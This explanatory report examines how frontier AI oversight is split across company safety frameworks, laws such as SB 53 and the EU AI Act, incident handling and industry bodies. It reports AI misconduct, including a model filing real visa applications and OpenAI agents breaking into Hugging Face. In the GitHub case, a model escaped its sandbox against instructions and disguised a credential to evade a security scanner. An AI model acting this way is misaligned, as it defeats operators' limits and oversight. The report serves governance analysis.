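# Fragmentation of AI governance: company safety frameworks, incident reporting and industry self-regulation

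## What are the parts of frontier AI oversight, and in what sense are they fragmented?

Frontier AI oversight is the rules, tests and reporting practices that apply to the companies building the most capable AI systems. No single authority runs it. It consists of the safety documents the companies write for themselves, their procedures for handling a misbehaving model, the outside organisations that examine their models, the bodies and pledges the companies create together, and a few laws.

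A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. The category has a vague boundary, and each law sets its own threshold. When the Australian government announced plans for a frontier AI law in November 2026, it described the law's scope only as "the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge of current technological capability", a phrase that appears in *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Piper Alderman.

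### The five parts

A safety framework is a company's published account of which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. It centers on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon, at which the company promises stronger safeguards or a halt. Company staff write the framework, run most of the tests and judge whether a model has reached a threshold. Twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with contributions from more than 100 experts.

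Internal handling starts once a model has done something it should not have. The general word for such behaviour is misalignment. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, defines it as AI systems acting in conflict with human goals or values, especially those of their designers or users. A misaligned system need not be malicious. A coding agent that deletes a failing test because its training rewarded clean test results is misaligned in this sense.

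An incident, broadly, is an event in which an AI system causes harm or breaks a limit that people set for it. A near miss did not become an incident but could readily have done so. Official definitions are narrower. In October 2026 the US standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency and the federal cyber-defence agency (CISA) issued ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks on their own. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) introduced the term "control incident" for significant uninstructed actions by an agent that compromise its operator's limits or oversight, whether or not they affect anyone outside. If an attacker tricked the agent into the action, the agencies count the action as instructed and do not treat it as the primary cause of a control incident. They also separate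 the idea from a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system is the target; in a control incident the AI system is the source. (The agencies write "super intelligence" throughout because, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains, an executive order told them to use it in place of "artificial intelligence". It implies no particular level of ability.)

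*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026. This looks very much like a control incident rather than a hack, since the department said that nothing had compromised its systems. If an engineer had noticed beforehand that the model could reach the live site and had closed the connection, that would have been a near miss.

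Companies largely decide for themselves whom to tell about such events, and their accounts appear in different places. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), which examines an episode at the UK's AI Security Institute, cites the institute's incident report, an OpenAI page of "Misalignment Reports and Notices", a Meta blog post and, for Google, a television network's news story.

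External evaluators include government institutes such as the UK AI Security Institute, non-profits such as METR, which measures what AI agents can do without human help, and commercial contractors. Most test models from outside the company, but embedded evaluators work inside it with almost as much access as an employee. In both cases, the company usually grants the access, and the two sides negotiate what the evaluator may examine and publish.

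Joint industry bodies are a form of self-regulation, in which an industry writes rules and applies them to itself, with or without government backing. The existing example is the Frontier Model Forum, founded by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. A stronger body may follow. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body modelled on the US regulator that oversees brokers and investment firms. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* adds that the three companies planned to run it without government oversight and hoped to launch it by early 2027.

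Companies also make voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law requires them to make or keep. For example, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. Trump called it "morally binding", but The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that it carries no penalties and names no agency to supervise it. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* raises the possibility that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, could still punish a company that doesn't do what it publicly announced.

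The remaining part of oversight is law, chiefly California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act. In *AI Goes Off Script*, Fischer and Presta (2026) find no US federal law that clearly requires a company to report that its agents have escaped their limits.

| Part | Who writes the rules | Who checks | Who can compel anything | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety frameworks | The company | Company staff, sometimes with an outside reviewer | Management; a few laws now turn some of these practices into duties | The public sees the framework and a summary of test results; the company keeps the rest |
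| Internal handling of misbehaviour | The company, with voluntary guidance from US agencies | Company staff | Management; the state only where an event meets a legal definition | Company staff, and whoever management decides to tell |
| External evaluators | The company and the evaluator, by agreement | The evaluator | Usually nobody: the company can refuse access | The company, then others as far as the agreement allows |
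| Joint industry bodies and pledges | The member companies, at times with a government | The members, or auditors they choose | Nobody directly; possibly the Federal Trade Commission after a broken public promise | The members, and the public where they publish |
| Laws | Legislatures and regulators | The agency that the law names, such as the EU's AI Office | The state, within its territory and above its thresholds | The agency first; the public sees what the law or the agency releases |

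The parts of oversight in the bottom row have almost all the power to compel, while those in the top two rows have most of the detailed knowledge of how models behave.

### How the parts came to grow separately

In 2023, AI companies already had products on the market, but very little law had been written for them. Governments instead asked the companies for promises, which they made at the White House that year and at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Britain set up its testing institute, and the companies began to draft safety frameworks with few examples to follow and no regulator to satisfy. Legislators began writing laws later, each for a single jurisdiction. By the start of 2026, according to Bengio and colleagues, most risk management was still voluntary, and only a few jurisdictions had begun to require parts of it by law.

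In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face, in the best known of that year's incidents. Nearly every part of frontier AI oversight then grew again. Within about four months, executives had signed the accord, the three federal agencies had published their practices, and Australia had announced its own regulator. A new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, put an official in charge of designing a channel for companies to report incidents to the federal government.

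An American attempt to unify some of this oversight had already stalled. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, relays a report by The Information based on unnamed sources. According to that report, the White House had drafted an executive order on a public-private regulator when Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly objected. Officials then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further.

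### Four meanings of "fragmented"

Having many instruments is not necessarily a problem. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) summarises an April 2026 discussion in which participants broadly agreed that the proliferation of rules is not the problem, and that some fragmentation is a natural by-product of working towards shared norms. A complaint about fragmentation therefore needs to be more specific. People use the word for at least four conditions. The examples below are all invented.

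Duties are duplicated when several authorities ask a company for the same thing. If an agent escaped from a test at a developer with offices in San Francisco and Dublin, staff would report the same incident to a state office, the EU and a contact in Washington, on separate forms with separate deadlines, with the test environment still in need of repair. Some participants in a discussion reported by Tanner and colleagues thought that reconciling overlapping obligations is hardest for smaller organisations and public bodies. Frontier developers have large legal departments and can probably handle it better than most. The planned industry body could add to the overlap because, according to 李, nobody had settled how it would divide testing with the US government's own centre.

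Conflicting definitions are a separate problem. If an agent opened a stranger's password file during a test and did nothing with it, the company would log a near miss because no harm followed. The evaluator running the test would log an incident because the agent left its bounds. A regulator whose rule covers only injury or serious damage would log nothing. Adding up the three registers would then give a number that means very little. Shared terms would help, and Tanner and colleagues report a wish for common taxonomies that, among other things, distinguish near misses from failures. One speaker also warned that some apparent divergence is only people moving in the same direction at different speeds.

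Better terminology does not help with problems that nobody is responsible for. For example, an AI agent trained in one country could scramble the berthing schedules of ports in four others on the same night. Each of the four governments would have a phone number for the developer, but none would be responsible for calling the other three or deciding who should ask for the agent to be shut down.

In the fourth condition, someone has the relevant knowledge but it doesn't reach others who could use it. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model behaves well only when it can tell it is being tested, and reports this to the developer under a confidentiality agreement. A rival company about to train a model in the same way never hears of the finding, and the regulator reads a published summary that omits it. Everyone has followed the rules. Bengio and colleagues describe a real version of this problem,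 in which policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test and monitor their systems, and developers, cloud providers and the platforms that host models share little information with one another.

These conditions call for different remedies, and fixing one can make another worse. A new reporting law, for example, might close a gap but also require the San Francisco company to file a fourth form.

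### A comparison of 21 instruments

The most direct attempt to measure who covers what comes from a single author. Franklin (2026), in *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, a post of April 2026 on the Effective Altruism Forum (an online discussion site where AI risk is a regular subject), compared 21 governance documents. Franklin chose them for prominence, geographic spread and relevance to frontier AI, and the set runs from the EU AI Act to company frameworks and the declaration that governments signed at the 2023 Bletchley summit. Against each document Franklin set 29 kinds of risk in eight groups, which makes 609 cells, and gave every cell a score:

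- 0 if the document does not mention the risk;
- 1 if it mentions the risk without any working provision;
- 2 if it contains specific requirements or recommended practices;
- 3 if audits, penalties, licensing or an oversight body stand behind the provisions.

The average score was 0.64 out of 3. After Franklin merged the 29 risks into their eight groups, 58% of the 168 cells scored 0, 30% scored 1, 10% scored 2 and 2% (three or four cells) scored 3. Nearly all of the cells that scored 3 belonged to the EU AI Act and the EU's Digital Services Act.

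On the risks closest to the frontier, the companies' own documents scored higher than the law. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks each scored 2.3 on alignment and control and 2.3 on security and conflict, while the EU AI Act scored 1.3 and 0.5. The order changes on economic risks, where Anthropic's document scored 0.3 and DeepMind's 0.0. Franklin takes this as a sign that companies write about dangers when controlling them serves their business, and leave out dangers they contribute to, such as market concentration. That may be so, but the scores don't establish motive, because a framework written to deal with dangerous capabilities would leave out unemployment whatever the company's interests were.

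Franklin states that no corporate document scored a 3 on any single risk, but the companies' average of 2.3 is impossible if every score is 2 or lower. Either some documents did receive a 3 on some risks or the group scores are not plain averages. The companies would still lead the EU AI Act if their average were capped at 2.0, so the ranking is probably right, but the size of the lead is doubtful. The study's design also explains much of the low overall average, because a law aimed at one danger scores 0 on most of the other rows even if it addresses that danger perfectly. Franklin concedes that the scale does not distinguish well-drafted provisions from poor ones, and that a 3 records an attempt at enforcement rather than a success. No second person scored the documents independently, though Franklin published the excerpts and reasoning behind the scores and invited corrections.

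In April 2026, Franklin found no instrument that dealt coherently with agents acting unsupervised. The federal practices that followed in October address this, but because they are voluntary, they would score at most 2.

A grid like this can reveal only one of the four conditions, the matters that nobody covers. Two documents that each score 2 on the same risk would look identical in the grid whether they duplicate, contradict or complement each other. The scores also don't record whether an organization shares its findings with anyone outside it.

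Other researchers have aimed for breadth. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, a joint project of Georgetown University's research centre CSET and the MIT AI Risk Initiative, used a language model to classify more than 950 governance documents. The team chose the model after comparing five models with six human reviewers on six documents. This is a limited check on the classification of the other 940 or so, but Franklin's scores have had no such check. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, part of the same project, shows that most documents refer to "AI systems" or "AI models" in general, with little emphasis on frontier systems.

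## How far do the companies' safety frameworks agree?

The companies share a basic method and agree fairly closely on what level of help with biological weapons is dangerous. They disagree about whether hacking needs a threshold and whether a company has to stop if its model crosses a threshold.

### How a framework works

A company's framework begins by naming the risks it covers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three "tracked categories": biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (AI that speeds up AI research). OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, not already possible with older tools, and either immediate or irreversible. "Severe" means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in 2025 because it did not meet these criteria.

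Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version effective July 2026) covers known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes positions, and automated research. The concern about misaligned systems applies mostly to AI companies themselves, where a model with wide access could interfere with how staff train and test its successors.

OpenAI sets two capability thresholds for each category of risk it tracks. In general, a model at "High" makes an existing kind of attack significantly easier, and a model at "Critical" makes an unprecedented kind possible. For biology, a model reaches High if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. A model reaches Anthropic's lowest threshold if it significantly helps people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use such weapons. A model that crossed one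 of these thresholds would probably cross the other. Both companies also have a higher threshold for novel weapons. OpenAI's covers models that could enable an expert to develop one, and Anthropic's covers models that could take the place of a world-leading specialist on a well-funded team.

The definitions differ more for AI research. OpenAI's Critical level requires either a superhuman research agent or a full generation of model improvement in one fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's threshold requires either models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or a doubling of the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation. The companies measure progress differently, so neither definition converts exactly into the other. But if automation made AI research three times faster, Anthropic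 would probably have reached its threshold, while OpenAI would still be below Critical unless it had a superhuman research agent.

OpenAI runs automated tests on every model that its framework covers, and decides in advance which scores would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. It tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, since an attacker might find a way around refusals. If the results are worrying or unclear, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group can ask for slower work, such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts. The group then weighs all the evidence rather than relying on test scores alone.

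Anthropic has moved away from fixed tests. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, in which staff use whatever evidence they have to argue how dangerous its models are. Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet say in detail beforehand which evaluations would show that a model had passed a threshold. In February, Anthropic (2026) wrote in its policy change log that it had concluded Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the company's threshold for AI research, but that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It has since rewritten the definition of that threshold twice, in April and July.

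Crossing a threshold is supposed to trigger safeguards. At the High threshold, OpenAI must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it releases the model, and must protect the model from theft during development. At the Critical threshold, it also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. OpenAI had not specified those safeguards when it published the framework, so it wrote that it would "halt further development" at that threshold until it had.

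Anthropic lists safeguards in two columns for each threshold. One column contains what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do. For known biological weapons, this includes filters that block dangerous requests, access controls, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and security measures. The other column contains what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do, which it says it cannot commit to doing on its own. For novel weapons, Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt security that would probably stop even well-resourced attackers from stealing a model. Its own plan for the same threshold is to extend its existing protections to more uses and share policy recommendations with governments.

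At OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, the company itself makes the final decision on whether safeguards are good enough. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decide, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the company's directors. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), a memo from Oxford University, reports that Google assigns responsibility to an AGI Safety Council and Microsoft to executive officers.

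### Five frameworks side by side

The frameworks resemble each other partly because some companies borrowed from others. OpenAI credits Meta's framework with helping to shape its five criteria, and says that its internal reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. The other companies define their thresholds in different ways. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets "critical capability levels", which resemble OpenAI's thresholds. Meta starts from catastrophic outcomes and rates how far a model would enable someone to cause them. xAI sets limits on how a model behaves in tests, such as how often it answers dangerous requests. The Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI columns below follow those companies' 2025 texts, and later versions may differ.

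| Risk area | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Meta (February 2025) | xAI (August 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Two thresholds: known weapons and novel weapons | High and Critical | One level | Moderate, high and critical risk | Limit on how often the model answers dangerous requests |
| Cyberattacks | No threshold | High and Critical | One level | Moderate, high and critical risk | Treated as malicious use, like weapons |
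| Automated AI research | One threshold | High and Critical | Two levels | None | None |
| Misalignment or loss of control | One threshold | No levels of its own, but some safeguards at other thresholds address it | Exploratory levels | None | Limit on how often the model is dishonest in a test |
| Harmful manipulation | None | None | One level | None | None |

All five companies cover chemical and biological weapons. The rows below that one have gaps, and two companies' entries in the same row can mean different things. OpenAI uses "Critical" to describe what a model can do, while Meta uses "critical" to describe the risk that remains in a particular scenario. Readers therefore can't tell from the label alone whether a "critical" model at one company is like a "critical" model at the other.

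### The Astra result under three frameworks

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached Critical, one of the company's cybersecurity levels. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had. Astra was the first model that the company had placed at that level.

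A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the material in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that became known more recently. Astra did far better on this test than OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two unreported flaws while taking it. In work led by human experts, Astra also broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer. On a hardened operating system, it went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control.

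OpenAI's own framework then required safeguards both for releasing Astra and for continuing to develop it. After the Hugging Face break-in, the company had already paused some training for two weeks. It continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls and held back a large training run until 28 August. In September it judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release, with access to the most advanced hacking abilities limited at first to a small group of testers.

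That judgement is difficult to check against the framework. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other layers of protection, such as monitoring, are supposed to catch what gets past the refusals. But the framework doesn't specify a sufficient refusal rate, and the 2025 text has no Critical standard, only the instruction to halt until there is one. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was still rewriting it on 18 August. The September announcement used the 2025 definitions.

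If Anthropic had obtained the same result, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* would not have required a halt or a delay, because Anthropic has no threshold for hacking. Some duties to analyse and publish could still apply indirectly. A model this good at breaking into computers might also be better at sabotaging the company's research, which would bear on the threshold for misaligned systems. Anthropic would then have to describe the model's abilities, its tendencies and the company's monitoring in a Risk Report. If the model was significantly more capable than earlier ones in ways that affect the four named risks, Anthropic would also have to publish an analysis of that model.

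Anthropic has nevertheless held back a model because of its hacking ability. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the company gave Mythos only to vetted organisations in April 2026 because it was concerned about how well the model found software vulnerabilities. CSIS points out that no authority could have forced Anthropic to do this. Anthropic's written policy therefore shows what outsiders could hold the company to, but it does not reliably predict what the company would do with a model like Astra.

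Google DeepMind does have a cybersecurity level, for models that help attackers enough to cause additional harm on a severe scale, and Astra would very probably meet it. Under the September 2025 text, Google DeepMind would then have to prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards make the risk acceptable, and an internal governance body would have to approve it before general release. The text does not require a halt in training at this level. So on paper, the same model would stop development at OpenAI until the company had specified new safeguards, delay general release at Google DeepMind until an internal review was complete, and lead to additional publications at Anthropic.

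This comparison assumes that all three companies would see the same evidence, and they might not. OpenAI chose the tests, built one of them itself, and combined the results with expert opinion. Another company could run different tests on an equally capable model and reach a different conclusion.

### Clauses that depend on rivals

OpenAI's framework addresses the possibility that a less careful competitor will release an equally dangerous model. Its section on "marginal risk" covers the risk that OpenAI's own model adds to what is already there. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that a rival has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, it may lower its own safeguards for that kind of capability. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

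Anthropic built a similar idea into the structure of its whole policy. Earlier versions contained a commitment to pause if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. Anthropic now argues that if one developer paused while the others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It has replaced the general commitment with promises that depend on the state of the competition. They apply to "highly capable" models, which are those that cross its threshold for automated AI research:

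- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development and release as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, it will match or exceed their overall level of protection, and will delay as needed to do so.

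Anthropic makes a third promise without the same restriction. If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up, but will not necessarily delay anything.

These clauses have opposite effects when a company cannot find out what its rivals are doing. OpenAI must keep its safeguards in place, because it needs proof about a rival before it can relax them. Anthropic has no duty to delay, because its promises to delay take effect only if it has proof about its rivals. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. It adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, but does not promise to.

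The clauses also connect documents that look independent. If a new company released a model that could automate AI research, with almost no protection against theft or misuse, OpenAI could lower its own safeguards as long as they stayed above the newcomer's. Anthropic's promise to match its competitors would not apply, since one of them would have no strong safety argument. Google DeepMind could also reconsider, because under its 2025 text its adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones. Even after the newcomer improved, Anthropic's promise would still not apply if OpenAI had lowered its safeguards too far in the meantime. One company's carelessness could therefore loosen the commitments of several others, and those commitments would not automatically tighten again.

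The companies have set some limits on this process. OpenAI can relax its requirements only if the overall risk does not rise meaningfully, and it must tell the public. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its rivals are dangerous anyway, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report, which must include a comparison with competitors. But the company that wants to proceed also makes the comparison. There is a good case for letting companies take their rivals into account, since a very burdensome safeguard that prevents nothing is hard to defend. A shared standard would meet the same concern without leaving each company to judge its rivals. Anthropic itself says third-party governance of all the relevant developers would probably be the best way to implement its industry-wide recommendations.

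### How the frameworks compare with ordinary risk management

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve AI companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers, from the non-profit SaferAI, accompany each of the 780 scores with quotations from the framework, an explanation and suggestions for improvement.

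Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%.

| Dimension | What it covers | Median | Best practices combined | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | Who decides, who checks and what the public learns | 20% | 75% | 55 |
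| Risk treatment | Safeguards and whether they keep working | 21% | 54% | 33 |
| Risk identification | Known dangers, unknown dangers and how harm could happen | 16% | 47% | 31 |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | How much risk is acceptable and how to measure it | 17% | 39% | 22 |

The gap is largest for governance, where companies could improve mainly by copying each other. Appointing an executive responsible for risk, for example, requires no new science, yet the median score on that criterion was zero. Anthropic scored 75% and three companies scored 25%. Copying would help less with risk analysis, where even the best practices combined reach only 39%, possibly because nobody yet knows how to do parts of it well for AI.

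Almost all the companies shared some weaknesses. Most scored near zero on looking for dangers nobody has thought of yet. All scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Safeguards against losing control of a model were often just research plans. Stelling and colleagues also found that companies qualified important decisions, including decisions to pause, with phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", which make the commitments hardly possible to break.

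These percentages measure how closely a document matches a particular idea of good risk management, not how safe a company is. A firm with excellent habits but a short framework would score worse than one that ignored a detailed framework. The criteria come from an earlier paper by Siméon Campos and others, and Campos also co-wrote the scoring study. People with a different view of risk management might choose other criteria or weights. The 54% figure also assumes that practices from twelve different companies would work together. Still, the main finding doesn't depend on the exact numbers, because at least one company had already put each practice counted in the 54% in writing.

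The scores are also becoming outdated. Anthropic scored 34% for a policy that it completely rewrote in February 2026 and revised four more times by July. The rewrite could raise its score because Risk Reports give outsiders more information. It could also lower the score, because Stelling and colleagues wanted companies to specify safeguards in advance, and Anthropic has stopped listing specific controls for future models because it found such lists too rigid. OpenAI added a second framework in May 2026 and announced in August that it was rewriting the first. The study is still useful as a baseline from before these changes.

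Ziosi and colleagues compared the 2025 frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international standards such as ISO 31000, a general standard for managing risk, and a related standard for medical devices. In these standards, risk is a combination of how bad an outcome would be and how likely it is. The companies' frameworks mostly set thresholds for what a model can do, often without explaining the choice of threshold or connecting a test result to a severity and a likelihood. In the Astra result, for example, OpenAI showed in detail that the model could break into well-protected systems, but the Critical level contains no estimate of how likely this is to lead to a catastrophe.

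The memo also describes strengths of the company frameworks. Some have procedures for reporting serious incidents, which general standards such as ISO 31000 do not explicitly address, and some bring in outside testers, which the standards rarely provide for. Standards also change slowly. ISO reviews its standards every five years, while Anthropic changed its policy five times in less than six months. Ziosi and colleagues recommend combining the discipline of the standards with the frameworks' attention to new dangers. Their diagnosis is close to that of Stelling and colleagues, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Campos and two other SaferAI researchers also worked on the memo.

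### What the law requires a framework to contain

California and the European Union now legally require safety frameworks, which were once voluntary. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), METR's guide for staff at AI companies, sets out the duties.

California's SB 53 requires a company to publish a "frontier AI framework" if it has trained a model with at least 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The company must follow its framework or face a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of a nearly final version of the bill, lists ten topics the framework must cover, including thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, protection against theft, responses to incidents and the risks of using a model inside the company.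 Each company decides what to say on these topics, and the committee noted that the bill did not prescribe any particular standards. A company may change its framework but must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Fining companies for breaking their own promises gives their lawyers a reason to keep those promises vague. The fine is also small, at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the rule covers. Stelling and colleagues observe that it is still legally unclear what would count as a violation. Phrases like "as appropriate" would make a violation even harder to prove.

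The EU is more prescriptive. Its AI Act places safety duties on companies whose models took at least 10^25 operations to train, a tenth of California's figure. A company can show that it complies by signing a Code of Practice, which requires it to give a framework to the EU's AI Office. Signatories have to cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. They must also set a security goal that includes defending against insiders, and the Code's definition of insiders includes models that try to copy themselves out of the company. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed the safety chapter. Meta did not, so it has to show compliance another way. Kodama and Chen gave August 2026 as the start of enforcement.

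The risks listed in law cover some of the gaps in the voluntary frameworks. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European rules (OpenAI, 2026). It has sections on harmful manipulation and loss of control, neither of which is a tracked category in the company's *Preparedness Framework*. Anthropic also uses separate compliance documents where the law goes beyond its policy. California and the EU both include cyberattacks among the risks to manage, so Anthropic must address them in those documents even though its main policy has no threshold for them. Each company therefore has more than one text. California's fine applies to the framework that a company publishes under the statute, so a promise that appears only in a voluntary policy may well fall outside it.

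CSIS compared nine sets of rules and proposals as they stood in June 2026: six bills from US states, the EU Code, the companies' Seoul commitments of 2024 and a proposal by Anthropic. Some of the bills had become law, and one had failed. All nine contain the same four duties, which are to have a safety framework, publish it, assess risks and reduce them. CSIS attributes this to the same companies, researchers and campaigners taking part in successive debates, and sees little sign that the EU simply exported its model.

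The rules differ more on what they apply to. Using public estimates from Epoch AI, CSIS found only three models above California's 10^26 threshold, from xAI and OpenAI, and about fifteen more above only the EU's lower threshold. The count for California is probably too low, since Kodama and Chen also treat Google and Anthropic as subject to both sets of rules. Definitions of catastrophe also vary. California's covers the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. A cyberattack that an AI system carried out on its own and that killed 200 people would meet California's definition, but it would fall well short of the thousands of casualties in OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

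New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires more detailed frameworks than California's law. An earlier version would also have barred developers from deploying high-risk models in the state, but legislators removed that provision.

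## What does a company do when its own model misbehaves?

Safety frameworks deal mostly with what a model is able to do. When a model does something it shouldn't, the company has to notice, judge how serious the event is, and decide whether to restrict the model and whom to tell. Company staff make nearly all of these decisions in private. Outsiders mostly learn about them from accounts the companies choose to publish afterwards. OpenAI published one of the more detailed accounts in July 2026.

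### The GitHub case

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model that OpenAI built to work on its own for very long periods. The company had allowed only limited internal use of it. In one test, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a significant improvement. Its instructions were to post the results only to Slack. But under the contest rules, entrants submit a "pull request", a proposed change to the project's public code on GitHub.

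The model followed the contest rules. It was working in a sandbox, a sealed environment meant to keep it from reaching the outside world. Earlier models had given up at this point, but after an hour this one found a weakness in the sandbox and submitted its pull request.

OpenAI quickly closed the pull request, but other entrants had already seen the training trick. Six later record-setting entries cite it. One of them came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which the company Prime Intellect was testing on the same contest. The leak did no obvious damage, but OpenAI could not undo it.

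In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. When a security scanner blocked it, the model disguised a login credential to get past. It was open about this in both its comments to the user and its written reasoning.

After incidents like these, OpenAI paused internal use of the model. It built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions better over long tasks, and made it easier for users to inspect what the model was doing. It also added a monitor that checks all the steps of a task together, since each can look harmless on its own. OpenAI then restored limited access.

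| Stage | What OpenAI disclosed | What OpenAI left out |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | It was monitoring the model's limited internal use | Who or what spotted the GitHub post |
| Judging severity | The failures that the new safeguards missed in a later test were all "low-severity" | Who made that judgement and what the levels mean |
| Stopping | It paused internal use; the new monitor can also pause a single session | Who ordered the pause, when it began and how long it lasted |
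| Restarting | It tested the safeguards on a small set of earlier cases | How many cases there were, what share the safeguards caught and who approved the restart |
| Telling others | It published an account on 20 July, several weeks after it began restoring access | Whether it told its board, GitHub or any public authority |

Outsiders can check part of OpenAI's account, because the pull request is in a public repository and GitHub records when it was opened. The disguised credential left no public trace, so for that case they can rely only on what OpenAI says. They also cannot tell whether the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews test results under OpenAI's framework, had any part in the pause.

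The evidence for restoring access is also fairly thin. OpenAI replayed some of the tasks in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards on, and reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions. But it had designed them in response to failures like these, so the test shows little about new kinds of failure. OpenAI also reports seeing no serious circumvention in the weeks since access resumed, which is encouraging if its monitoring is good enough to detect it.

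When OpenAI's new monitor pauses a session, it alerts the user, who can review what happened and let the model continue. So the first person to judge a possible incident is the employee who wants the task finished. This makes sense for false alarms, which OpenAI says it is still trying to reduce. OpenAI does not explain when a case must go to someone other than the user.

### Finding incidents and judging how serious they are

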